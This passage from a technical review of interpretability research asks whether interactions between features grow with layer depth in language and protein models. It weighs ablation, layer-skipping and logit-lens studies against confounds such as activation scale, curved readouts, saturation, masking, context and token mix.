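The interaction between a and b disappears from the output-side column after the first layer because u already contains that interaction, and the experiment removes u as a single part.

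SAE features can hide earlier combinations in the same way. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) point out in *PolySAE* that an ordinary SAE may give "Starbucks" its own feature instead of building it from "star" and "coffee". Removing that feature would then count as a single effect. Their autoencoder adds products of features when it reconstructs an activation, so its interactions describe how features combine within a layer, while those in Ma and colleagues' experiment describe what later layers do with those features.

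A decrease with depth in the interactions between a layer and the output therefore does not contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that a three-way interaction between months rises steeply around layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Ma and colleagues' residuals for the same model decrease from layer 8 to layer 21, though on other tasks. Running both measurements on the month prompts would allow the two trends to be compared on the same task.

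### Rises near the end

Llama's residuals rise between layers 21 and 27 for all three behaviours in the table, and for copying they end above where they started. Gemma's rise between layers 22 and 29 for factual statements and indirect objects. For comparing numbers, the residual also rises between these layers, from 0.056 to 0.215 in Llama and from 0.021 to 0.064 in Gemma. The last layer sampled in Mistral was 24, so the measurements may have missed a similar rise.

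The affine result doesn't rule this out, since it constrains only the end point, and several layers remain after layer 27 of Llama. One possible cause is the size of the removed features. If the response is roughly quadratic, halving every contribution halves the single effects but reduces each interaction to a quarter. The residual compares squared values, so it also falls to about a quarter. Ma and colleagues found a lower residual in eight of nine cases when they removed only half of each contribution. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, similarly reports that linear estimates work fairly well for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for the whole residual stream. If the 16 features make up more of the activation near the end, the residual could rise even though fewer layers remain. Removing the same fraction of the activation's length at every layer would test this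 explanation.

What the remaining computation does may also matter more than how much of it there is. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied the error in estimates that treat the rest of the model as linear. For a change δ in an activation, the main error is ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of the output score. The same matrix determines the interaction between two changes u and v, which is approximately uᵀHv. The paper found that most of the error comes from the network after the changed component, and that the curvature of that later network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself.

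That supports the idea that the later computation creates the interactions. But in Pythia-410M, on the indirect-object task, the predicted relative error was highest in layers 11 to 15 of 24 rather than in the earliest layers. The heads that perform the task are in those middle layers. An early change passes through more layers, but the additional layers may respond to it almost linearly.

### A result in the other direction

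Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that interactions between attention heads become more important in deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They removed random subsets of the 96 heads in layers 1–3, 14–16 or 30–32, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. The share of variation in accuracy due to interactions rose markedly with depth, especially for heads in the same layer.

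Their procedure can create such interactions by itself. When they remove heads from a layer, they scale up the remaining ones to compensate. Suppose a layer has two heads that contribute a and b to a score. Keeping both gives a + b, keeping only one gives 2a or 2b, and keeping neither gives 0. The interaction is then (a + b) − 2a − 2b + 0 = −(a + b), even if everything after the heads is linear. This happens at every depth, but it would make up a larger share in late layers if the heads' single effects there were weaker.

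Accuracy is also a less additive readout than a logit difference, because an answer changes only when one option overtakes another. Ma and colleagues added 16 fixed SAE directions to Llama-3.1-8B, each at a different layer, and measured its accuracy on 1,400 questions. The first-order residual was 0.64, compared with the 0.03 to 0.08 they found with logits at layer 21. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the readout probably explains some of the gap. Repeating the head experiment with logits and without the rescaling would show whether the rise is real.

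### What the choice of features leaves out

The residual depends on how many features the experiment includes. At layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B, the residual for comparing numbers rises from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20. It leaves out interactions with features outside the chosen set, which are never removed. If a chosen feature matters only when one of those features is present, the fit records an effect of the chosen feature alone. The experiment chooses the most active features, which may not be the ones the behaviour depends on.

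Another SAE might not learn the same features either. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs repeatedly on the same data with different random starting points and ranked features by how much damage removing each one did. In the five worst-affected models, only about 4% to 12% of the top 50 features had a match in another run, compared with 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 90% in the two Gemma-2 models. These rates may not apply to Ma and colleagues' features, because Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs and ranked features by damage instead of activation. Using different features is unlikely to reverse the depth trend, since even random mixtures show it, but is more likely to change the exact residual at a given layer.

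Changing only one token position also misses interactions between positions. In the month task, the model has to relate months at different places in the prompt. If later attention combines features from two of these months, an experiment that changes only the first position measures the combination as a single effect. Removing the two features separately and together would reveal the interaction.

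## Whether later layers combine earlier results

The interaction share can be large at layer 60 even if layers 30 to 60 did not combine anything, because early interactions can persist in the residual stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied the update each layer adds to the residual stream and how it depends on earlier updates, to find out what late layers do themselves. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. Most of the main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. They conclude that the second half of the layers mostly refines a prediction that the first half prepared.

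### The size and direction of each update

The simplest test is to divide the length of a layer's update by the length of the residual stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio is fairly steady in the first half of the layers, drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers.

The ratio of update length to residual stream length would decline somewhat anyway. Each layer normalises its input, so at the start of training all the updates have about the same expected length, while the stream keeps growing. If the stream started at zero and each update had length 1 and was at right angles to all the earlier ones, the stream would have length 2 after 4 layers and 8 after 64. The next layer's ratio would fall from 1/2 to 1/8. Csordás and colleagues expect this growth, and add that weight decay, which keeps weights small during training,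 discourages later layers from compensating with larger updates. But this explains a gradual decline better than a sudden drop.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each update and the stream. A negative value means the update cancels part of what is already there, a positive value means it strengthens it, and zero suggests the update adds something new. After the first few layers, the values are mostly negative until the middle of the network, where they turn positive.

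Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured where this change of sign occurs in twelve models based on Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On three sets of questions, the change occurred between 56% and 75% of the way through the network in 35 of 36 cases. Larger models had more layers after the change, but these layers did not make up a larger fraction of the network.

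Neither the size nor the direction of an update shows whether a layer combines earlier results. A layer could combine two earlier results into a new vector that is short but important. If the same layer also strengthened an old feature, the cosine similarity would be positive and hide the new vector, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge.

### Skipping a layer

A more direct test is to skip layer s, so that the residual stream passes it unchanged, and see how the update of a later layer l responds:

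‖update of l − update of l with s skipped‖ / ‖update of l‖.

A value of 0 means layer l does the same thing whether or not layer s runs. Csordás and colleagues take the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a model might use some late layers only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the model's predictions about as much. Layers in the second half therefore contribute to the predictions but seldom build on one another's results.

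This is good evidence against long chains of steps in the second half, because if removing a result doesn't change a layer's update, that layer isn't combining the result with anything. A large change is harder to interpret, since the update of a layer that only doubled its input would also change. But late layers that don't use one another's results may still combine results from the first half. Suppose layer 20 computes u, layer 25 computes v, layer 50 computes "u and v" and layer 60 computes "u or v". Skipping layer 50 would leave layer 60's update unchanged, even though both layers combine u and v.

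The test also partly repeats the previous one. If a late layer's update is small compared with the residual stream, skipping it barely changes the input to the layers above, so their updates will usually change little. In at least one case, a later layer does build on an earlier result. In the month task, the three-way interaction at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, just past the middle of the model, depended on a pairwise interaction present at layer 15.

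In a variant of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those later tokens, apart from a few near the top. Some decline is inevitable because a layer's update can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, so the last layer's update can't reach them at all. But that doesn't explain why the effect falls so early.

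The model's prediction starts to become readable at about the same depth, around the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues found this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output weights to the activation at an earlier layer. This supports their view that late layers refine a prediction. The exact depth of the transition depends on the measure, however. For Qwen2.5-14B on one dataset, Hu and colleagues put it at 58% of the network's depth by cosine similarity, but at 85% and 96% by two measures based on the logit lens. They describe their metrics, especially those based on the logit lens, as somewhat unstable.

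Some models don't divide their work at the midpoint. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers make little use of one another's results from previous tokens. Layers start combining these results at around layer 40, and a single layer collects most of the information. If much of the combining between tokens happens that late, the second half of this model does more than refine earlier results.

### Questions that need more steps

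A layer can use a result only after an earlier layer has produced it. Csordás and colleagues therefore expected models to use later layers for questions with more steps. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. If three layers have effects of 2, 1 and 1, the score is (1·2 + 2·1 + 3·1)/4 = 1.75. Raising the third effect to 3 raises the score to about 2.17.

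MQuAKE questions require chaining a known number of facts, and MATH problems have difficulty levels. In tests with 20 questions at each level, the score did not increase with the number of facts or with difficulty.

Csordás and colleagues also replaced one token's activation at a given layer with an average activation, to see how deep into the network that token mattered. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens, including those for later steps, mattered until about the middle of the network. They take this as a sign that no composition is happening. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear.

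That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Adding several numbers requires no interaction, so a layer can do it in one step. Multiplication does require interactions, but a network that multiplies in pairs needs only two rounds for four numbers and three for eight. Doubling the number of factors would add only one round, which could easily be missed with 20 questions per level. A model may also have memorised the answer to a two-step question, or fail to solve it, and in either case it would not be combining earlier results.

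Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that the depth scores average over all the tokens of an answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the first token of a longer answer needs more depth than the rest, and averaging can understate a change in that token. If a harder question moved the first of six tokens from a depth of 20 to 26 and left the others at 20, the average would rise by only 1.

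Curth and colleagues used family stories with one-token answers instead. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Each story chains 2 to 10 relations, and there are 100 stories of each length. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

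To trace where information moves, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story and then restored the original activation at a single token and layer. With longer chains, the models generally integrated information between tokens over more layers, starting in earlier ones. A depth score might not rise in this case, and could even fall, because the additional work happens in lower layers. Curth and colleagues call the evidence for pretrained models limited, and longer chains also make the prompts longer. But the result shows that a flat depth score is compatible with a model using more layers for more steps.

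Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, and in four examples inspected by hand, the models used more depth for later steps. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem mainly affected the last one or two tokens before the answer. So the architecture permits this kind of composition, and its apparent absence in large language models probably has more to do with training.

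### Predicting a deep model from a shallow one

If a deeper model used its extra layers for new computations, the activations in those layers should be hard to predict from a shallower model's activations. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. They trained 1,344 linear maps, one from each layer of the small model to each layer of the large one. They measured a map's error as the length of the difference between the predicted and actual activation vectors, divided by the length of the actual vector.

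Layers at the same relative depth matched best. Layer 14 of the small model, for example, would correspond roughly to layer 24 of the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model is more likely to do the same kinds of computation in smaller steps than to add new kinds at the end.

A linear map suits this question because it can't create an interaction that the small model's layer lacks. But the error is not sensitive to small components. If a new interaction made up 1% of the activation's squared length and a map predicted everything else perfectly, the error would be only 0.1. The divisor also includes the mean activation, which can be large, so a map that predicts little more than the mean can have a fairly low error. The best match between two layers therefore doesn't rule out new interactions in the deeper model. Csordás and colleagues also note that the result comes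 from only one pair of models.

Greater depth does seem to help. Csordás and colleagues found that the number of layers predicted performance across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, even after accounting for width. In their view, the extra layers help by making finer adjustments to the prediction.

### The same tests in protein models

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, repeated the analysis on 26 protein language models from seven families. These models learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text. Many of them fill in masked amino acids using the context on both sides, so there are no "later tokens" to measure. For those models, Siji and colleagues masked 15% of each sequence, skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at the masked positions where they had not skipped it.

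Late layers again had little effect on later computation. In the ESM2 family, this was already visible at 35 million parameters and grew stronger with size. In the 15-billion-parameter model, skipping many of the layers in the second half changed little. Siji and colleagues also used each layer's activation to predict the effects of mutations in 217 experiments. In the larger ESM2 models, the predictions were good by the middle layers and improved only slightly near the end.

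There were three notable differences from the language models:

- The models that don't generate sequences from left to right had a second region of weak effects among their early layers.
- In ESM3, which learns from protein structure as well as sequence, the early layers had the weakest effects. Its mutation predictions hardly improved over the first 60% of the layers.
- In ProGen3, which sends each amino acid through only some of its subnetworks, the pattern did not grow stronger with size.

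Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers of ESM3 mainly bring its two kinds of input, a protein's sequence and its structure, into a common form. The activations for the two were very similar until about 60% of the way through the model, and then they diverged. So a region of weak effects is common in these models, but not always at the end. The replication also has the limits of the skipping test, which can miss late layers that combine early results independently of one another.

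### Nonlinear steps in late layers

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) seems at first to contradict the idea that late layers do simple work. Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every position separately. Balogh replaced the MLP in one layer at a time with the linear function that best matched its outputs on 10,000 tokens, then measured the percentage increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text.

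In GPT-2 Medium, the average cost per token tended to rise towards the later layers, for every type of word. But this growth does not describe the whole network, because replacing the first MLP was catastrophic. Other models differed further (layers count from 0):

| Model | Number of layers | Cheapest MLP to replace | Most expensive MLP to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, without layer 0 | 24 | Layer 8 (+1.6%) | Layer 23 (+12.3%) |
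| GPT-2 Large | 36 | Layer 5 (+0.4%) | Layer 31 (+3.7%) |
| Pythia-160M, 5 layers tested | 12 | Layer 5 (+8.6%) | Layer 2 (+117.9%) |
| Pythia-410M, 6 layers tested | 24 | Layer 12 (+3.1%) | Layer 6 (+28.6%) |
| Pythia-1B, 6 layers tested | 16 | Layer 6 (+7.4%) | Layer 2 (+31.7%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | Layer 10 (+1.9%) | Layer 0 (+513.2%) |

In all four Pythia models, the layer with the highest cost is in the first half. The full results for Pythia-2.8B show high costs in the first and last layers and low costs in the middle.

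A step can also be nonlinear without combining its inputs. Suppose an MLP computes ReLU(u − 1) + ReLU(v − 1), where u and v are each 0, 1 or 2. As u goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the first term goes from 0 to 0 to 1, which no linear function can match. Yet the effect of u is the same whatever v is, so u and v don't interact. Similarly, a late MLP could need its nonlinearity only to suppress weak candidates for the next word and strengthen strong ones. Csordás and colleagues' account of refinement is therefore compatible with the last layer relying heavily on its nonlinearity.

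A small average increase in loss does not rule out interactions either, because replacing the MLP leaves attention intact, and attention can combine tokens by itself. The average also hides rare cases. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in a token's loss was 0.003, but the increase exceeded 0.45 for one token in twenty. A layer might combine inputs on only a few tokens and still be essential for those.

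Balogh found that whether a word needs the nonlinear step depends on context. Lists of words that needed it in one set of Wikipedia articles barely predicted which words needed it in another (a correlation of 0.04). This result doesn't require an interaction between each word and its surroundings in the MLP, because a classifier given only the contextual part of the activation predicted the need about as well as one given the full activation.

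### A layer's position and a network's depth

"Deeper" can refer to a later layer of one network or to a network with more layers. If the interaction share rises from layer 1 to layer 4 of one network, we still don't know whether a four-layer network learns more interactions than a two-layer one. Comparing networks is harder, because adding layers usually adds parameters.

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) trained models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Whenever they added layers to a model, they made its MLPs narrower so that the parameter count stayed the same. After fine-tuning, they tested the models on new combinations of familiar elements. For example, a model that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence had to handle it as the object.

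The deeper models did better, even when Petty and colleagues compared models that were equally good at predicting text. But on three of the four tasks, the gains levelled off after two to six layers. On two of the tasks, they separated new uses of words from new sentence structures, such as more deeply nested clauses. Depth helped mainly with the new uses of words. Even deep models consistently failed on the new structures, which seem closer to what stage-by-stage construction should make possible. Csordás and colleagues cite this work as finding that depth does not help compositional generalisation, but it found that depth helps up to a point.

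The protein study by Rahimimovassagh and colleagues allows both comparisons in one experiment. Its plain multilayer perceptrons have two, three or four hidden layers, and the table gives the share of each layer's variance that comes from pairwise interactions:

| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 5.7% | 11.2% | – | – |
| Three hidden layers | 5.1% | 7.6% | 17.0% | – |
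| Four hidden layers | 5.0% | 6.3% | 11.4% | 18.0% |

Within each network, the share rises from layer to layer, but at layer 2 it is smaller in deeper networks. Halfway through, the two-layer and four-layer networks have similar shares (5.7% and 6.3%), which fits the idea that a deeper network spreads the same process over more layers. That idea does not fully explain the results, because the last layer has a larger share in the three-layer and four-layer networks than in the two-layer network.

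The deeper perceptrons also predicted third-order interactions better. The R² between predicted and measured interactions rose from 0.123 with two hidden layers to 0.296 with three and 0.340 with four. In the three designs that first turn each amino acid into a separate token vector, the average R² rose only from 0.20–0.23 with two layers to 0.25–0.27 with four, and none of these gains was significant. The plain perceptron had the most room to improve because its R² was the lowest with two layers, but it also had the highest R² with four.

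No design improved significantly on fourth-order interactions. The deeper perceptrons also had more parameters. Narrowing their layers to keep the total constant, as Petty and colleagues did, would help separate the effect of depth from that of size.

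## Other explanations for growth with depth, and the controls that test them

The main experiments measure different interactions, at different places and on different scales:

| Experiment | What interacts | Where the effect is read | Scale | Shape over depth | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Image patches or words | Linear probe on each layer | Divided by the layer's average gap between full and masked input | High orders appear later; in some networks they weaken near the end | Correction for slight noise |
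| Biscione and Bowers | Added context and original image | Activations at each layer | Relative change in distance | Near zero, then negative, then sometimes positive | Second distance measure |
| Singhvi and colleagues | Words, stretches of sound or pixels | Final output | Divided by the length of the output vector | Not measured | Fixed distances between inputs |
| Arora and colleagues | Three months | Residual stream at the last token | Interaction share | Pair A–B peaks at layer 15; triple rises at layers 17 and 18 | Control prompts, ablation, shifts to other answers |
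| Yan and colleagues | Task and current token | Residual stream late in the sequence | Interaction share | Rises to 51% for Markov chains; stays near zero for dice | Regression on the logits |
| Houghton and colleagues | A word and its grammatical class | Residual stream at the word | Interaction share | Rises from under 1% to between 5% and 24% | Checks for noise, context and readout |
| Rahimimovassagh and colleagues | Amino acids at four positions | Hidden activations | Interaction share | Rises | Networks of different depth and design |
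| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Pairs of attention heads | The same heads at the next token | Synergy rank minus redundancy rank | Peaks in the middle | Snapshots from early training, ablation |
| Ma and colleagues | Features within one layer | Final output | Interaction share | Mostly falls, with some late rises | Random mixtures of features, weighted-sum readout |
| Csordás and colleagues | An earlier and a later layer | The later layer's update | Relative change | Weak in the second half | Separate test of effects on later tokens |

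In four of the ten experiments (those on months, Markov chains, grammatical classes and proteins), the reported interaction share rises from layer to layer within one network. Using the share avoids some of the problems of raw interaction strength, but several other causes can make it rise.

### Growing activations

Multiplying the output of the AND unit ReLU(a + b − 1) by 10 raises its interaction under masking from 1 to 10. The variance due to the interaction rises from 1/16 to 100/16 and the total output variance rises from 3/16 to 300/16, so the interaction's share of the variance stays at one third.

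Growth in scale can change the interaction's share of a layer's variance unless the whole layer grows by the same factor. Suppose a layer has one unit that copies a, with a variance of 1/4, and one that computes a AND b. The interaction then accounts for 1/7 of the layer's variance, or about 14%. If the next layer copies the first unit unchanged and multiplies the second by 10, the share rises to 100/304, or about 33%, even though the next layer hasn't combined a and b any further.

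Dividing each unit by its standard deviation removes this effect, so the share in the example becomes 1/6 in both layers. But a unit that barely varies then counts as much as any other, so the method can exaggerate interactions too small to affect later layers.

This matters in transformers because a few dimensions of the residual stream often have far larger means and variances than the rest. Houghton and colleagues therefore ran their analysis with and without standardising each dimension. For nouns and verbs, the interaction share in the last layer changed by at most 0.004 in any of the six models. The overlap between the word effect and the class direction was more sensitive. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 0.0055 with standardisation and 0.0234 without. The same check would be easy to run on the month and Markov activations.

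### A curved readout

The score a + b has no interaction, but its exponential does. With inputs of 0 or 1, exp(a + b) takes the values 1, e, e and e², so the interaction is

e² − e − e + 1 = (e − 1)² ≈ 2.95.

Taking the logarithm removes it again. Whether a and b interact therefore depends partly on the scale the experimenter chooses for the output.

If activations grow with depth, a nonlinear readout can also make the interaction's share of the variance rise. Suppose a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 (masked) or 1. The interaction between them then accounts for about 10% of the variance of exp(a + b). If a deeper layer triples the score to 3(a + b), the interaction accounts for about 29% of the variance of the exponential, although the score is still a plain sum. Dividing the interaction by the gap between the outputs for the full and fully masked inputs doesn't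 remove the increase, because the ratio still rises from 0.46 for the original score to 0.91 for the tripled one.

Probabilities and the log-odds of probes with more than two classes contain exponentials. The scores in these formulas probably grow with depth, because classes become easier to separate. Part of the growth in interactions in the ten-class image experiments of Cheng and colleagues could therefore come from the exponentials. Measurements made directly on activations don't have this problem.

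A readout that only computes weighted sums can still change the interaction share, because it gives some directions in the activation more weight than others. Houghton and colleagues compared the last hidden layer with the output scores computed from it, using the same tokens. The interaction share changed by at most 0.045, from 0.235 to 0.280 in Pythia-160M. The share of the class effect changed more in some models. It rose from 0.049 to 0.123 in the largest of their three BabyLM models, which were trained on a small set of language available to children. Their result for interactions in the last layer therefore depends little on this choice of readout.

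### Saturation

A saturating unit stops responding once its input is large enough. The unit min(a + b, 1) outputs 0 with neither input and 1 with either or both, so its interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The AND unit has an interaction of +1. Both units have the same absolute strength and the same interaction share, one third. A curve of absolute strength or of shares therefore can't distinguish deeper layers that require several inputs together from those that respond fully to any one of them.

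Larger activations can push a unit into saturation. If the layer below sends signals half as strong, the unit computes min((a + b)/2, 1), which takes the values 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1 and has no interaction. Doubling those signals produces an interaction of −1. This interaction is real, because the second input adds nothing once the first is present, but it results from redundancy rather than from a feature that needs both inputs.

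The sign of an interaction separates the two cases when inputs have a natural "absent" state, as they do under masking. Months have no such state, so the sign depends on how we label the values. If we swap which value of the input a counts as 1, the interaction of the AND unit changes from +1 to −1, although the unit does the same thing. The length of a vector has no sign, so we need another kind of evidence for the shares measured in residual streams.

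Interventions can test whether redundancy explains an apparent interaction. When Arora and colleagues shifted the pairwise term to a different interval, the model's answer moved by the corresponding number of months, which redundancy between two months would not explain. Nobody has run a comparable test on the interaction between words and grammatical classes.

### Masked inputs unlike the training data

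A photograph with most of its patches replaced by an average colour is unlike anything in the training set. Cheng and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2022), who found that masked regions can influence a network's errors more than the visible regions do. Cheng and colleagues also cite a method by Ren and colleagues (2023) for learning better neutral values, but did not use it. BERT's original training included mask tokens, but rarely, if ever, a sentence with nine of its ten words masked.

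Masking could make interaction order appear to rise with depth. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for an intact image and 1 if any of ten patches is missing. Its Harsanyi dividend is −1 for the group of all ten patches and zero for every smaller group except the empty one. A response to damage would then look like a tenth-order interaction between the patches, whatever they show. Such a unit has to depend on the whole image, so in a convolutional network it is more likely to appear in a late layer.

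The data do not match this extreme case, because Cheng and colleagues found almost no interactions at the four highest orders. A gradual response to missing patches could still produce lower-order interactions. Repeating the experiment with blurred patches, or with patches from other images, would show which interactions depend on the neutral value.

The interaction's share of the variance also depends on how often inputs are present. If each input to the AND unit is present with probability p, the interaction accounts for (1 − p)/(1 + p) of the variance. This is 3/5 when p is 1/4, 1/3 when p is 1/2, and 1/7 when p is 3/4. Using the same p at every layer prevents this effect from creating a trend with depth, but shares from experiments that use different values of p remain hard to compare. Ma and colleagues also tried keeping each feature with probability 3/4, which leaves activations closer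 to normal. Adding pairwise terms still improved their predictions of how unseen combinations of features would rank.

The four experiments with rising shares don't mask anything. They use complete prompts, sequences, sentences and protein variants, so masking can't explain their results.

### Context dependence

A word's activation can depend more and more on its context without any interaction between the two. Suppose a layer computes

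activation = word vector + context vector,

with the two vectors at right angles and the vectors of different contexts at right angles to one another. If the word vector has length 1 and the context vectors have length r, the cosine similarity between two occurrences of the same word is 1/(1 + r²). It falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.2 as r increases from 0 to 1 and 2. The activation becomes more specific to its context purely by addition.

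Two studies from 2019 measured context dependence of this kind. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared representations of the same word in different sentences, such as "dog" in a sentence about running on a road and in one about bacon. In BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (an older model that isn't a transformer), these representations became less similar towards the higher layers.

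Activations in a layer can all point in roughly the same direction, which makes any two words look alike. In that study, the average similarity between randomly chosen words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. To control for this, Ethayarajh subtracted the baseline at each layer, and context dependence still grew with depth.

The activations for words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among the most context-dependent, even though these words have few distinct meanings. This result makes more sense if the activations hold information about the surrounding text, which a model could store mostly by addition.

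*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how strongly each input token of BERT affects the activation at a given position, using gradients, which give the effect of a very small change. The median contribution of the token at that position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last, with the rest coming from other tokens.

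A network whose layers only took fixed weighted averages of neighbouring vectors would show a similar decline, even though fixed averages create no interactions. Gradients computed at a single input can't distinguish averaging from interaction. If two tokens interact, changing one changes the gradient with respect to the other, but this study did not measure that change. Brunner and colleagues also found that a linear map could still identify 93% of the original tokens from the last layer, despite the mixing.

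In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's activations, and used its error to measure how much context the token stores. Determiners and punctuation stored the most, and nouns the least. Across 13 models, tokens that stored more context also tended to change more linearly from one layer to the next, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.56. Storing context therefore does not seem to require unusually nonlinear processing, which is a further reason to distinguish the two. However, the measure combines all layers, so it does not show change with depth.

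### Context in the study of grammatical classes

This confusion is especially likely for the interaction between a word and its grammatical class, because the model has to infer the class from context. Houghton and colleagues used 78 word forms, such as "walk", that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. They averaged each word's activations within each class and applied functional ANOVA to the averages.

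Suppose "walk" as a noun often follows "morning", while "play" as a noun often follows "school". A layer that only added the preceding word's vector to the current one would then add a different vector, on average, for each combination of word and class. Functional ANOVA would count part of that difference as an interaction between word and class.

To test this, Houghton and colleagues predicted each word's activation from the activation at the preceding position, using a linear map trained on other words. The predictions reproduced 8% to 21% of the observed interaction at the last layer. In the BabyLM models, they reproduced up to 44% a quarter of the way through the network, and less after that. Replacing the linear map with a small nonlinear network changed these figures by at most 3 percentage points. The interaction at the preceding position also stayed flat with depth, while the interaction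 at the word itself grew.

This is good evidence that carried-over context does not explain the growth. It doesn't completely rule out additive effects, because attention at the word can collect information from earlier positions that the preceding activation does not contain. Placing every word in the same noun sentences and the same verb sentences would remove the difference in contexts.

Sampling noise is a related problem. A typical word occurs only 15 to 19 times in each class, so its average still depends partly on which sentences were sampled. With 78 words and two classes, about half of this noise ends up in the interaction term. Context accounts for about 65% of the variance of a token's activation in the last layer. With 18 occurrences per average, we estimate that noise would add about 1.8 percentage points to the interaction, which measures only 2% to 8% of the same variance.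 If context had more influence in deeper layers, noise alone would make the measured interaction grow with depth.

Houghton and colleagues avoid this by splitting the occurrences into two halves, calculating the interaction in each, and taking the dot product of the two results, so that independent noise averages out. In simulations with no interaction, the method gave a median of 0.0001 or less, even when the variance across contexts was 50 times larger than the variance between words and classes. Arora and colleagues' experiment doesn't have this problem because it includes every combination of months.

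### Layer width

A narrow layer may have too few units to represent an interaction. Houghton and colleagues' artificial language has 60 word forms and 4 classes, so the interaction between them can span up to 59 × 3 = 177 independent directions. A hidden layer of 8 units has only 8, and these must also represent the words and classes themselves.

They trained networks with 8 to 256 hidden units. In their regression, each doubling of the width of ReLU networks multiplied the odds of the interaction share (the share divided by one minus the share) by about 1.37, which amounts to a factor of almost 5 from 8 units to 256. The word form alone accounted for a smaller share in wider layers.

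A network whose later layers are wider could therefore show interactions that grow with depth because of the added width. But part of the width effect may come from how well the networks learned the language. The median prediction error, measured as KL divergence, was 0.65 at the narrowest width and 0.0016 at the widest, so the narrow networks may have failed to learn many of the interactions.

Width can't explain growth within a standard transformer, because its residual stream has the same width at every layer. The same is true of MLP-7, the perceptron in the study by Cheng and colleagues, which has 1,024 units in each layer. VGG-11 is harder to judge because its later layers have more channels (features at each image position) but fewer positions.

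Width also seems to matter less in comparisons between large models. For nouns and verbs, the interaction share at the last layer was 0.235, 0.248 and 0.246 in Pythia models with widths of 768, 1,024 and 2,048. In BabyLM models of the same widths, it was 0.099, 0.126 and 0.108. The share was about twice as high in Pythia at every width, so other differences between the families, such as the amount and kind of training text, probably matter more than width in this range.

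### The mix of tokens

An average over tokens can change because the mix of tokens changes. Suppose that, at some layer, the interaction share is 40% for nouns and verbs and 10% for all other tokens. The average would be 19% in a text where nouns and verbs make up 30% of the tokens and 28% in a text where they make up 60%, although the share for each kind of token is the same in both texts.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*. They tested whether early layers matter more for mathematics by comparing worked solutions to GSM8K math problems with Wikipedia text. They moved the activations in either the first or the last third of the layers 20% of the way towards their average and measured the loss of accuracy. Their main score is how much more accuracy mathematics loses than Wikipedia text when the early layers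 are disturbed, minus the same difference for the late layers. They call this score an interaction, but it is between layers and types of text, not between inputs.

The overall score was positive in every model, which seems to show that early layers specialise in mathematics. Separating the tokens by type gave a different result:

| Model | All tokens | Whitespace only | Without whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|
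| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | +0.518 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.043 | +0.822 | −0.033 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.042 | +0.716 | −0.013 |

Whitespace made up 8% to 10% of the tokens to predict in the math solutions and less than 3% in the Wikipedia text. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70% to 91% of positions in the math solutions, whatever the correct token was. Accuracy on actual spaces then rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. The apparent specialisation of early layers thus came mostly from the models predicting spaces too often when their late layers were disturbed.

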